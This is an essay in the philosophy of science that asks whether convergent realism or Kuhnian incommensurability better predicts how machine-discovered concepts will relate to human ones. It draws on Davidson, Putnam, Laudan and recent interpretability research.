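# Incommensurability and convergent realism as models for machine-discovered concepts

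## The two models and what they predict about machine concepts

Convergent realism and incommensurability are two accounts of what happens to concepts when scientists replace one theory with another. Philosophers of science developed them for human science, using cases such as the move from Newton's physics to Einstein's. Some researchers in artificial intelligence have since taken them up because learning systems now arrive at categories, variables and ideas of their own, called machine-discovered concepts. The accounts lead to different expectations about how these concepts will relate to human ones once the systems are more capable than people.

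### Concepts, theories and two accounts of change

A scientific concept is a category or quantity that scientists use to sort and describe things, such as planet, mass, gene, or temperature. A theory is a connected body of claims, often with equations, about how those things behave and why. What a concept means depends partly on the theory around it. Ptolemy counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, and Copernicus did the reverse. One can say either that Copernicus corrected the list of planets or that he attached an old word to a new category.

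Convergent realists hold that the theories of mature sciences are approximately true, that their central terms refer to things that exist, and that later theories come closer to the truth while keeping what was right in earlier ones. Hilary Putnam and Richard Boyd advocated a strong form of scientific realism in the 1970s (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Scientific Realism and Antirealism*). Larry Laudan, a critic, listed the claims of the convergent version in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). Besides approximate truth and reference, his list includes the claims that a good new theory explains why its predecessor succeeded and that a new theory preserves the relations and apparent referents of the old one, which becomes a limiting case. This means that the old theory's results follow from the new one when some quantity becomes very small or very large. For example, Newton's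 gravity follows from general relativity where gravity is weak and speeds are low.

Defenders of incommensurability think some changes of theory replace the concepts themselves, so that the terms or standards of the old and new theories do not match one to one. There is then no neutral language into which both theories could be translated for a point-by-point comparison. Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend popularised the word in 1962, borrowing it from geometry, where no unit measures both the side and the diagonal of a square exactly. Kuhn later narrowed the idea to taxonomic incommensurability, in which two theories sort the same objects into kinds that cut across each other, and a cluster of interdefined terms cannot be fully translated. He repeatedly denied that this made theories impossible to compare or science irrational, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability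 of Scientific Theories* notes.

### Where a machine's concept may sit

Both accounts concern theories that people write down. A machine's concept may instead be encoded in a neural network, which affects what it would mean to translate the concept.

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds them up and passes on a transformed result. Training runs examples through the network and changes the weights a little at a time to reduce its errors. Nobody programs the network's categories by hand. Each layer turns an input into a list of numbers, which is the representation of the input at that layer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a representation as a function $f: X \to \mathbb{R}^n$, which assigns $n$ numbers to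 every input in a domain $X$.

A feature is a pattern in those numbers that goes with some property of the input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite a network that researchers had trained only to label photographs. On the way to recognising cars it had developed detectors for wheels and windows. A pattern that merely correlates with wheels would not count, on their account, as a representation of wheels. They adopt three tests from Jacqueline Harding:

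- **Information.** A second, smaller model can read the property off the numbers.
- **Use.** The network performs worse when researchers remove that information.
- **Misrepresentation.** Researchers can copy the wheel pattern into the numbers for a picture without wheels, and the network becomes likelier to treat the picture as having them.

These are good tests for concepts that people can already name. Someone has to specify the property before the second model can learn to detect it, so the tests would miss any category without a human name.

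A learning system may also write out a theory, as an equation or in sentences. The concept is then a term in a language, and Kuhn's questions apply to it much as they apply to Newton's "mass". Good predictions don't guarantee that such a theory exists. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a network may map observations directly to predictions without any explicit theory of the entities and mechanisms behind them.

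In a proof, a new concept usually enters as a definition or an intermediate claim that later steps depend on. A reader can check every step and still not see why the definition is useful. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) offers a formal way to compare two mathematical practices, such as a human one and a machine's. A partial translation is a pair of maps, one carrying a chosen set of formulas from the first language into the second and the other carrying a chosen set back. Formulas outside those sets have no counterpart in the translation, and it is hard to know when to stop looking for one. Researchers may classify a concept as foreign when an analogue exists in an unfamiliar form, or use enormous computing power to decipher what turns out to be standard mathematics in a cumbersome form. The paper has no general solution to this problem.

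### Four things that can happen to a human concept

Suppose a system more capable than people builds a better theory of a domain where people already have a theory. Translating a concept means restating it in words one already has, while learning it means acquiring a new concept. Given this distinction, four outcomes are possible for a human concept.

| Outcome for the human concept | What people can do with the machine's concept | Nearest case in human science |
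|---|---|---|
| Kept and refined | Recognise it as a corrected version of their own | Newtonian gravity beside general relativity, as realists read it |
| Replaced but translatable | Define it in words they already have | A modern reader lists the bodies that Ptolemy called planets |
| Replaced and not translatable, yet learnable | Acquire it from scratch, through use and examples | Kuhn learning what Aristotle meant by "motion" |
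| Beyond learning | Perhaps detect it and measure its effects | None |

Aristotle's "motion" shows why the third outcome differs from the second. As a graduate student, Kuhn found whole passages of Aristotle's physics nonsensical until he saw that the word covered growth, alteration, generation and corruption as well as change of place. No single modern word has that range of meaning, yet he learned to read the text.

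The boundaries between these outcomes are disputed, and how one classifies a case depends partly on one's theory of meaning. A modern reader can learn from a list of Ptolemy's planets which bodies the word covered, but not why anyone would group them together. Feyerabend considered Newtonian mass, length and time incommensurable with their relativistic counterparts, so for him the textbook example of refinement is a replacement.

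A convergent realist expects a machine to keep and refine the central concepts of mature sciences. Researchers can test this by checking whether the machine's theory yields the human results as a limiting case and explains why the human theory worked, and whether systems that different people build from different data arrive at much the same concepts. But the restriction to mature sciences leaves a large exemption. If a machine discarded most of the vocabulary of psychology, a realist could reply that psychology was never mature.

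A defender of incommensurability expects some clusters of terms to be replaced by new ones that cannot be translated into the old, but that people can learn with effort. Two machines that predict equally well might also sort the same objects differently. Kuhn denied that nature guides science to one uniquely correct theory, and on his view nothing would guide machines to one either.

Neither account by itself predicts concepts that people cannot learn. People built every theory that Kuhn wrote about, so somebody had learned each of its concepts. Laudan's list concerns theories and the world and does not cover whether a given reader can follow a theory. Predicting the fourth outcome requires a further premise about the limits of human memory, time or attention, and both accounts are compatible with one.

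Realism can even make the fourth outcome more likely. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* lists three pressures towards concepts unlike ours. Reality may allow many ways of dividing it into categories, which is close to Kuhn's own view. There may be more useful abstractions than the ones people use. Or the truth itself may be very strange, so that a learner moves further from human concepts as its model of the world improves. This last argument starts from a realist premise. The essay holds that it applies to theoretical and mathematical concepts and much less to "dog" or "chair", since the features people already use may be the best guide to what belongs in those categories. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) adds that two networks could converge on the same distinction while people still lacked an adequate description of it. Agreement among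 machines is therefore weak evidence that people will understand them. Realism still gives people a starting point. If the machine's theory preserves the relations in theirs, they can at least begin with the part that reduces to what they know.

### How AI researchers have used the two accounts

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that networks with different training converge on one shared statistical model of reality, and it draws explicitly on realism. Huh and colleagues cite Putnam's work of 1982 and the term "convergent realism" in the paper. On their project page, they describe scientists converging on truth through observation and add that "our position is that deep nets work similarly". Gröger, Wen and Brbić have since disputed the measurements behind the hypothesis in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of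 Representation in ML*, object to the hypothesis on philosophical grounds. If a pattern in a network responds to dogs and also, in poor light, to horses, its correlations alone do not settle whether it represents dogs, dogs-or-horses or a certain outline, and neither does finding the same pattern in a second network. Similar representations are compatible with the weaker claim that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

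Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a different argument for realism. They adapt the standard argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from true, and argue that a network's success at predicting new cases would likewise be a miracle if its representations corresponded to nothing in the world. The strength of this argument depends on how broadly the network succeeds, and they concede that a network may have memorised some of its answers or may rely on faulty heuristics.

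The same paper contains the clearest definition of an alien concept. Let $C_M$ be the set of concepts that a machine understands and $C_H$ the set that its human interpreter understands. If $C_M$ lies wholly inside $C_H$, the interpreter can follow everything the machine uses. Otherwise, $C_M \setminus C_H$ contains the machine's concepts that the interpreter lacks. A person could come to understand some of these with effort, translation or a good explanation. The rest are the alien concepts, $C_A$, which matter to the machine's computation but which people cannot grasp.

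The definition blurs Kuhn's distinction between translating a concept and understanding it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts "effectively untranslatable" in one place and "fundamentally incomprehensible" in another, but Aristotle's "motion" may be untranslatable, and Kuhn understood it. Their appendix shows that they need the second reading, because it separates concepts that people already have from concepts that people could acquire given the right explanation. An alien concept is then one that nobody can in practice put into human terms, even newly coined ones, and $C_A$ corresponds to the fourth outcome. They conjecture that little or nothing of importance falls there, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within a certain "explanatory complexity class", and in its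 weak form they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for either form and do not define the complexity class.

Drawing human and machine concepts as overlapping sets also forces each concept to be either shared or not. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, who use a similar diagram in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), note that a machine's notion of sentiment differs from the human one. Whether "sentiment" counts as shared depends on how much difference one tolerates. They propose coining new words for such cases, which in effect assumes that people can learn many of the machine concepts they don't yet share.

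Pierucci and colleagues divide concepts differently. They write $M$ for the distinctions a model represents and uses, $H$ for those with an adequate human counterpart, and $X = M \setminus H$ for the rest. They argue by counting that $X$ could be large. If a network's possible states form an infinite set, and any subset of them is a possible property, then some properties have no finite description, because finite descriptions can be listed one after another and, by Cantor's theorem, the subsets of an infinite set cannot. This is sound, but it is about arbitrary subsets, most of which no network uses. An actual network also runs on numbers of limited precision, so it has some finite number $N$ of states and $2^N$ properties. Somebody could in principle write out each of these properties, though the descriptions would be impossibly long. Pierucci and colleagues accept both points and treat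 the contents of $X$ as a matter for experiment.

Fewer papers have drawn on incommensurability than on convergent realism. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) recasts it as a partial mapping between two subjects' representations, so that one can ask where the mapping holds and where it fails. *Natural Latents* (2025) begins with the questions of when scientific concepts carry over to a new theory and when an AI's concepts translate into a person's, and treats them as one mathematical problem.

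### What kinds of evidence bear on the choice

The most direct evidence would be a machine that had overturned a mature human theory. *Quo Vadis?* (August 2026) judged that AI systems had not yet made discoveries comparable to the most transformative in the history of science. The available evidence is therefore indirect, and each kind is incomplete.

Arguments about meaning can show whether an untranslatable scheme of concepts is possible, but not how common one would be. The history of science records real cases of concepts being replaced, but people made all the replacements, so it cannot include concepts that humans couldn't learn. A derivation can show that old equations follow from new ones, though Feyerabend would answer that the symbols no longer mean the same thing. Theorems state conditions under which one learner's concepts must translate into another's, but someone still has to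 check that real learners meet those conditions.

Experiments on neural networks study machine concepts directly, but their methods tend to find familiar ones. Pierucci and colleagues observe that most methods start from a property people can name and then look for it inside the model, so the human-looking concepts in the published record may partly reflect where researchers have searched. Language models have also learned mostly from human writing, so they would share concepts with people whether or not the structure of the world leads different learners to the same concepts. The remaining evidence comes from cases where people tried to learn from a machine. A success shows that the concept was learnable, but a failure is harder to interpret because the student can't tell a poor explanation from an alien concept.

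## Whether a scheme of concepts can be untranslatable

Some of the possible outcomes for human concepts can occur only if a concept can lack a translation. The American philosophers Donald Davidson and Hilary Putnam argued that it makes little sense to say this of a whole system of concepts. If they were right, a machine could disagree with people on any number of points, but nobody could intelligibly say that it thought in wholly foreign terms. They were attacking Kuhn and Feyerabend, who meant different things by incommensurability.

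### From different worlds to different kinds

Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) divides the history of a science into periods of routine research under one paradigm and revolutions that replace it with another. A paradigm is an achievement that a research community treats as its model, together with the concepts, methods and standards that come with it. Kuhn held that in a revolution scientists revise the list of problems a theory has to solve, use old terms in new relations to one another, and end up working in a different world, in some sense he admitted he could not spell out.

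When a science changes which problems it tries to solve, it can lose answers it once had. Philosophers call this Kuhn loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many physicists at first rejected Newton's theory because it did not explain why pieces of matter attract one another. Followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected any theory of mechanics to explain this. Once Newton's theory was accepted, physicists dismissed the question as illegitimate, and it returned only when general relativity offered an answer.

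Kuhn came to hold that scientists share certain values, such as accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, but weigh and apply them differently, so that no rule dictates the choice between two theories. This is methodological incommensurability, and it could arise over a machine's theory that people understood perfectly. Suppose the theory forecast storms better than current meteorology does but didn't explain why storms form. A shipping company and a physicist would agree about which forecasts had come true, but the company might call the theory progress and the physicist might call it a loss, and on Kuhn's view neither need be irrational.

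Kuhn's talk of different worlds caused most of the trouble with incommensurability. Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, finds several ideas in it. Sometimes Kuhn meant only that a scientist's concepts influence what he perceives. Elsewhere he wrote as though science did not need a nature that stays fixed while theories change, although he also insisted that the world does not change with the paradigm. On a more modest reading, he meant that the old words come to refer to different things. By the early 1980s Kuhn was defending a view close to this one, which he called local incommensurability. On this view, most words that two theories share keep their meanings, and translation fails only within small groups of interdefined terms.

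### The planet example

Kuhn's later work explains why such groups resist translation. Kind terms are words such as "dog", "gold" and "planet", which scientists use to state laws and generalisations. According to Kuhn's no-overlap principle, two kinds in one vocabulary may share members only if one kind contains the other. "Dog" and "animal" can belong to the same vocabulary because every dog is an animal, and "dog" and "cat" can because nothing is both. Ptolemy's "planet" and Copernicus's "planet" cannot, because the two kinds share some members and neither contains the other.

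| Body | In Ptolemy's astronomy | In Copernicus's astronomy |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | Planets | Planets |
| Sun | Planet | Not a planet; the planets circle it |
| Moon | Planet | Not a planet; it circles the earth |
| Earth | Not a planet; the planets circle it | Planet |

Ptolemy's and Copernicus's kinds of planet share five members. Ptolemy's also includes the sun and moon, and Copernicus's also includes the earth, so neither contains the other. A Copernican who adopted Ptolemy's word as a second kind term would have to expect Mars to circle the earth as a Ptolemaic planet and the sun as a Copernican one. "Planets orbit the sun" makes no sense to a Ptolemaic astronomer, because his planets include the sun.

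This does not quite show that Ptolemy's word is untranslatable. Sankey points out that a phrase can often translate a word that has no single-word equivalent. "A body that wanders against the fixed stars, as seen from the earth" picks out the right seven bodies, but like a bare list, it leaves out why Ptolemy took them for one natural group with common laws. Whether that loss counts as a failure depends on how much of a word's role in its theory a translation has to preserve.

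Kuhn's stronger example is phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning bodies release. A modern chemist can describe many of the situations in which they used the word, but some of the descriptions use "principle" and "element" in senses that modern chemistry also lacks. A reader has to learn the three terms together before using any of them. Unlike Ptolemy's "planet", "phlogiston" can't be translated with a phrase, because the phrase would need words that raise the same difficulty.

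### Feyerabend's version

In *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962), Feyerabend argued that no formal account of reduction or explanation works for general theories. He called two theories incommensurable when neither can be deduced from the other and no prediction of one can logically agree or conflict with a prediction of the other. He reasoned that a theory fixes the meanings even of the observation reports deduced from it. An Aristotelian and a Newtonian can both say "The ball fell down," but the Aristotelian means that impetus pushed the ball towards its natural place, and the Newtonian means that gravity pulled it towards the earth's centre of mass. Looking back twenty years later in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn wrote that he had used the term more broadly than Feyerabend, and that Feyerabend had made more sweeping claims for it.

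If Feyerabend is right, a machine's theory could not explain the success of a human theory by yielding its results, as convergent realists expect of a successor. But he infers too quickly from changed meanings that logical relations fail. If everyone swapped the meanings of "left" and "right", both words would change their meanings, but translation would still be trivial. To establish untranslatability, one has to show that some term of one theory cannot be defined in its rival. Feyerabend attempted this for "impetus", which he defined within medieval mechanics and then argued was indefinable from Newton's principles.

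He also held that experiments can decide between incommensurable theories. His example was Brownian motion, the jittering of grains in a fluid. The success of Einstein's predictions about it supported the view that heat is the motion of atoms over a rival thermodynamics without atoms. On this view, researchers could discover that a machine's theory predicted better than theirs without translating it.

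### Davidson's argument

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, first ties schemes of concepts to languages. Speakers of French and English can share a scheme because each language translates into the other. Two people therefore have different schemes only if translation between their languages fails. He treats total failure, in which no significant range of sentences can be translated, separately from partial failure.

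A quick argument against total failure of translation is that any evidence that a creature's noises cannot be interpreted is equally evidence that they are not speech. Davidson accepts the conclusion but thinks the argument, stated so simply, merely makes translatability part of the definition of a language. So he asks whether defenders of alternative schemes can say what makes something a language without mentioning translation. They usually answer that a language stands in a certain relation to reality or experience. Davidson finds two versions of this relation, in which a language either organises the world or fits the evidence.

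He compares the idea that a language organises the world to organising a closet. Someone can arrange the shoes and shirts in it, but would be baffled if told to organise the closet and leave its contents alone. A language can likewise organise the world only by grouping the things in it. An interpreter who claims that foreign speakers group things differently must already share concepts with them that pick out the same things. The mismatch between two languages can therefore only be partial.

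Fitting the evidence is something whole sentences and theories do. A theory can fit all the evidence gathered so far and be false, so Davidson considers the totality of possible evidence, past, present and future. For a theory to fit that, he argues, is just for it to be true. An alternative scheme would then be one that is largely true but untranslatable. He doubts that people understand truth apart from translation, and cites a condition that the logician Alfred Tarski placed on theories of truth. For every sentence $s$ of a language, the theory must yield a statement of the form

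$$s \text{ is true if and only if } p,$$

where $p$ is a translation of $s$ into the language of the theory. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. If a sentence has no translation, nothing can take the place of $p$.

Davidson has a separate argument about partial failure of translation. Suppose a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls are similar two-masted boats, so he has either mistaken the boat or uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. An interpreter who knows only which sentences a speaker accepts has to work out the speaker's beliefs and meanings together, and can begin only by assuming that the speaker is right about most things. Davidson calls this assumption charity. He concludes that we can identify differences only against a background of agreement, and that no principle or evidence forces us to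 call them differences of concept rather than opinion, or the reverse. He therefore rejects both the claim that people have different conceptual schemes and the claim that they all share one.

Sankey (1990), *In defence of untranslatability*, objects to several of these steps. Fitting the evidence is not the same as being true, because a theory could fit everything anyone will ever observe and still be false about what nobody can observe. People recognise codes before they break them, and identify writing in dead languages before they can read it. Failing to find a test for an untranslatable language would show that no such language exists only if untestable claims were meaningless. Sankey describes a linguist who masters an alien language from scratch and notices a predicate that works like "is true" in English, in that attaching it to a sentence yields something assertible exactly when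 the sentence is. She could recognise truth in that language without translating it.

I find these objections persuasive against the claim that total failure of translation is unintelligible, but Kuhn's later thesis does not depend on them. Kuhn claims only that translation breaks down locally, and Davidson grants that local breakdowns are intelligible.

### Putnam's charge and the bilingual historian

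In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam objected that it is "totally incoherent" to call Galileo's notions incommensurable and then describe them at length. He added that if past scientists' words really had no modern equivalents, people today would have no grounds for regarding those scientists as thinkers at all.

The charge would succeed if the description were written in the language that lacks the concept. Sankey replies that a historian describes two theories in English, which has a larger vocabulary than either theory. The historian can explain "impetus" in English and then show, without contradiction, that Newton's principles do not suffice to define it. Putnam also assumes that understanding a foreign expression requires translating it. Feyerabend answered that people can learn a language from scratch, as children do when they have no other language to translate it into.

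*Dubbing and Redubbing* bases Kuhn's answer on the same distinction between learning a language and translating it. A historian who works through an old text becomes bilingual but may still be unable to translate its sentences into modern vocabulary. Kuhn illustrates how such a language is learned with Newton's "force", "mass" and "weight". Students first need some words for objects, positions and velocities. Definitions then play only a small part. Teachers show examples of forces, such as a stretched spring or a heavy body, along with cases where no force acts. Kuhn remembered that a block of ice sliding across a sheet of glass helped him give up the idea that a thrown ball needs a force and a falling stone does not. Students learn the words together with laws that connect them, so they learn about the language and the world at once.

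Kuhn accepted that a speaker of one language can, with enough imagination and effort, understand anything that can be said in another. Applied to machines, this would mean that they have no concepts humans cannot learn, much as the Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds. But his account of learning assumes that the student already has a suitable vocabulary, that a manageable number of examples is enough, and that someone who uses the terms correctly can supply them. A concept that depended on a thousand other unfamiliar concepts, or that took millions of examples to learn, might fail these conditions without being untranslatable in any deeper sense.

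### The reply from reference

Another response to Kuhn grants that meanings change but denies that this matters much. On the causal theory of reference, which Putnam helped to develop, speakers attach a word such as "gold" to samples, and it goes on referring to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples. People who knew nothing about atoms could therefore talk about the same metal as modern chemists. Philip Kitcher applied a related idea to phlogiston chemistry. Joseph Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" sometimes referred to oxygen, for instance when he meant a gas he had collected and breathed. On other occasions, when the description "air without phlogiston" fixed what he meant, the phrase referred to nothing. A historian can say in modern terms what, if anything, it referred to each time.

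In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1982), Kuhn objected that Kitcher requires a translation to preserve only reference. A translation of Priestley that used "oxygen" in one sentence and something else in the next would hide why he used a single expression throughout. Kuhn had some sympathy for the causal theory of reference as a way of tracing continuities, but he thought it held only in the periods between revolutions. In a revolution, scientists reattach a whole group of terms to the world. The history of "planet" supports him, since the sun was among the samples to which astronomers first applied the word, and they later excluded it.

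Two theories that refer to the same things can be compared, even if they cannot be translated into each other. Ptolemy's followers and Copernicus's followers could both predict where Mars would appear on a given night, and anyone could look to see who was right. People can compare a machine's theory with their own in the same way wherever its predictions concern things they can identify.

### Crediting a machine with concepts nobody can interpret

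Suppose a network forecasts storms better than any meteorologist, but nobody can interpret the internal states that produce the forecasts. Davidson's argument still allows researchers to say that the network uses unfamiliar concepts. The forecasts give wind speeds at particular places and times, and people must be able to read them to call them successful. So the failure of interpretation is local, with a large area of agreement around it.

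Predictive success is only part of the missing evidence. It shows that something in the network tracks regularities in the weather, unless the network has memorised old cases that resemble the new ones. Researchers can learn more by adapting the test for use. If removing one internal pattern spoils the forecasts for some storms but not others, they have reason to think the network draws a distinction, and some idea of where it applies, before anyone has a word for it. Davidson's interpreter had much less evidence, only the sentences that a speaker accepts.

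Davidson could answer that such a pattern is not a concept, since he thinks concepts belong to creatures with beliefs and a language. But that would not make the storm network's categories any easier to understand.

Davidson's argument about partial failure of translation causes more difficulty. A system might regroup patients whom doctors now diagnose with asthma. This could mean that the doctors were wrong about who has asthma and the system has refined their concept, or that the doctors were right and the system uses a different concept. Davidson holds that nothing forces us to choose between these descriptions, in which case the line between refining a human concept and replacing it is partly a matter of convenience. Kuhn's later account offers some help because it concerns groups of related terms rather than single words. If the regrouping also changes neighbouring diagnoses and the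 generalisations about causes and treatment, replacement is the better description.

People may also ask one system to explain another's concepts. Davidson considers a similar chain, in which English speakers can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, which has no direct translation into English. He asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating. If the Saturnian reported something unexpected, we would have as much reason to think we had misunderstood Saturnian as to think Plutonians had strange concepts. A model that explains another model's concepts is in the Saturnian's position, although researchers could check whether its explanations predict what the other model does.

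Local replacement without translation is coherent, since historians have learned phlogiston chemistry and can explain where translation fails. Davidson's and Putnam's arguments allow for individual concepts that people cannot learn, provided that people can interpret enough of what surrounds them. It remains open whether a wholly uninterpretable system of concepts is possible, and such a system would be hard to distinguish from noise. These arguments bear on which outcomes are coherent, but not on how often each will occur. Even if Kuhn is right about phlogiston and Davidson is right about total failure, machines could keep nearly every concept of modern chemistry or replace the central terms of one science after another.

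### Fazi on deep learning

In *Beyond Human*, the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi (2020) applies incommensurability to neural networks, claiming that human abstractions and a network's have no common measure. One example is a network that learns from thousands of scans to recognise a handwritten zero. A person sees something like an upright oval, while the network detects complicated patterns of lighter and darker pixels. Another example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without records of human games. Her main premise is that sharing an abstraction requires some common experience, and that people and machines have none. People who try to explain such systems may therefore find nothing to translate, because no human representation of the abstraction ever existed.

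The handwriting example supports less than Fazi needs. People chose the category "zero" and trained the network to reproduce it, though the network uses different cues. Kuhn allowed that two people can use the same terms in the same way while relying on different features, as two maps with different coordinate systems can both locate Chicago. By his standard, the network and a human reader share the category to the extent that they agree about which marks are zeros, and anyone can count the disagreements. Fazi's claim is more plausible for the intermediate patterns that the network uses to reach its answer, since nobody chose those. AlphaGo Zero is a better example because it had no human games to copy. Even so, it plays by the same rules as people and for the same result, so winning games is a common measure of its moves and theirs.

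The premise about common experience is also doubtful. A program that tests whether a number is prime shares no experiences with its user, yet the user knows exactly which distinction it draws. Fazi could reply that a programmer wrote that distinction down in advance, whereas a deep network finds its own. But then the obstacle is the lack of a specification, which researchers might one day supply.

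Her other argument draws on the statistician Leo Breiman's contrast between statisticians, who want an understandable model of the process behind their data, and machine-learning researchers, who want accurate predictions. She infers that algorithmic models are not meant to represent anything. But the intentions of the people who train a network do not determine what it ends up representing, and the tests for information, use and misrepresentation apply regardless.

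Fazi aims for "a radical version of the concept" rather than applying Kuhn's or Feyerabend's notion of incommensurability unchanged. This makes her position harder to defend, because Kuhn could answer Davidson and Putnam by pointing to the large vocabulary that rival scientists share, and she denies that people and machines have any such common ground. Elsewhere she is more cautious. She describes the abstractions as inexpressible "at present", and accepts that comparing human and machine thought is unavoidable, if always incomplete.

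Her criticism of research on explainable AI is more convincing. She notes that an initiative of DARPA, the US military's research agency, sought translations between machine and human terms. She also cites Kuhn's point that people may be able to understand a term even if they have no equivalent for it. A search for existing English labels would miss any concept that a person could learn only from examples and alongside the other concepts it depends on.

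## What abandoned theories suggest about human concepts

Each time people replaced a scientific theory, they kept some of its concepts, corrected others and dropped the rest. Convergent realists see this history mainly as correction. Their critics point to successful theories whose central concepts scientists later abandoned. Both sides have used this history to predict what will happen to present concepts, and anyone guessing what more capable learners would do with those concepts has to start from the same cases.

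### Putnam and Boyd on convergence

Putnam (1975), in *What Is "Realism"?*, started from the fact that theories about electrons, curved space-time and DNA correctly predict what people observe. If these things exist and the theories describe them at least partly correctly, this success needs no further explanation. If there are no electrons, it is a miracle that theories about electrons predict so much. Philosophers call this the no-miracles argument.

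Putnam took the argument for convergence from Richard Boyd. If scientists wanted only better predictions, they could accept any new theory that kept the old one's correct predictions and added more. In practice, scientists usually look for a theory that also makes the old laws approximately true in certain circumstances, which is often the hardest way to build a successor. Boyd explained this with two principles, that the terms of a mature science typically refer and that its laws are typically approximately true. A scientist who believes both can rule out any theory that makes the old laws badly wrong, which leaves far fewer to consider. Putnam credited this strategy with discoveries from Neptune to the positron, and Boyd held that it works because the principles are true.

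Convergent realism requires old terms to still refer to real things, even though nobody now accepts the old descriptions. Nothing exactly fits Niels Bohr's early description of the electron, for example. Putnam's solution was to give past scientists the benefit of the doubt. Particles with the charge and mass that Bohr described do exist, and he would have accepted a reasonable correction to the rest, so he was talking about them. Bohr himself kept the word "electron" when he helped to develop quantum mechanics. Putnam did not extend this charity to phlogiston. He also saw that if every generation's entities turned out not to exist, as phlogiston did, people would have to conclude that their own terms referred to nothing either.

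Putnam's views changed, though less than many accounts suggest. In the late 1970s he adopted a view he called internal realism, on which a statement is true if people could verify it under ideal conditions. He later gave that up. According to Bastianelli's *Putnam's no Miracles Argument*, Putnam wrote in 2012 that he had always regarded himself as a scientific realist and still defended the no-miracles argument. But he also still held that two theories can describe the same facts with different objects and both be right. On that view, a machine's physics could be correct even if it described different objects from ours, and human physics need not be wrong.

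### Laudan's objections

In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan separated the realist position into five claims and argued against each.

| Realist claim | Laudan's objection |
|---|---|
| Theories in mature sciences are typically approximately true, and newer ones are closer to the truth | Nobody has defined approximate truth so that it guarantees successful predictions |
| The terms of these theories refer | Early atomic theories did badly although atoms exist, and ether theories did well although the ether does not |
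| New theories preserve the relations and referents of old ones, which become limiting cases | A theory without an ether cannot yield the ether's density in any limit |
| New theories explain why their predecessors succeeded | A theory with more confirmed predictions is better whether or not it explains a rival's success |
| Together these claims best explain the success of science, which confirms them | Critics deny that success is a reason to believe a theory true, so they will not accept the same inference in favour of realism |

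Laudan's main historical case was the family of invisible fluids in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century physics, including the optical ether and caloric, neither of which physicists believe in today. Physicists explained reflection, refraction and polarisation as the behaviour of an ether that filled space. Augustin Fresnel's ether theory predicted a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a round disc, which experiment confirmed. James Clerk Maxwell thought the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity. Chemists and physicists treated heat as a fluid called caloric and used it to explain conduction, radiation and the role of heat in chemical reactions.

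Laudan listed twelve successful theories whose terms do not refer, including phlogiston, and guessed that one could find six of these for every successful theory whose terms do. He gave no count to support the ratio. Some theories on his list, such as the theory that illness comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids, are also poor comparisons for modern physics. The philosopher Peter Vickers later collected twenty cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* reproduces. Several are harder to dismiss, including Bohr's prediction of the spectral lines of ionised helium and Paul Dirac's work on the positron. Putnam had counted the positron as a success for convergence.

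### The pessimistic meta-induction

The gloomy inference that Putnam wanted to block is older than his paper. In 1893 Leo Tolstoy argued by analogy that people would one day regard some of the science of his time much as his contemporaries regarded medieval scholasticism. Philosophers now call it the pessimistic meta-induction. One way to set it out is:

1. Many past theories predicted and explained observations successfully for a long time.
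2. By the standards of present science, most of them were false about what lies behind the observations, and many of their central terms referred to nothing.
3. Present theories do not differ from past ones in any way that would spare them the same fate.
4. So present theories are probably false too, and many of their central terms probably refer to nothing.

The philosopher Mary Hesse called the third premise the principle of no privilege.

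Whether Laudan meant to argue this way is disputed. In *Scientific Realism*, Lyons reads the 1981 paper as using successful false theories as counterexamples to the claim that successful theories are approximately true, though he notes that Laudan endorsed the induction in books before and after it. A realist who treats success as good but fallible evidence of approximate truth can accept a few counterexamples, so their number still matters.

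If we read the ether theories as counterexamples, they weaken Ayonrinde and Jaburi's version of the no-miracles argument, because Fresnel's theory also succeeded on a new and surprising case. A network might likewise predict well using an internal variable that corresponds to nothing, while its other parts track something real.

### Which theories and which parts should count

Realists often reply that only mature sciences matter, which excludes the theories of phlogiston and bodily humors. Laudan objected that some realists define a mature science as one in which each theory is a limiting case of the next. This makes convergence in mature sciences true by definition, so no evidence could count against it. The restriction also doesn't exclude his best cases, such as the ether, which belonged to physics. Putnam himself thought that physics was mature if any science was.

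Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos gave a better reply in the 1990s. They argued that a successful prediction supports only the parts of a theory that helped to produce it. In Psillos's version, the prediction supports a hypothesis if the rest of the theory could not yield the prediction without it and no other suitable hypothesis could replace it. He argued that caloric theory's successful predictions did not need the assumption that heat is a material substance, because weaker assumptions were enough. If later scientists kept the parts that produced these predictions, the success of caloric theory does not count against realism.

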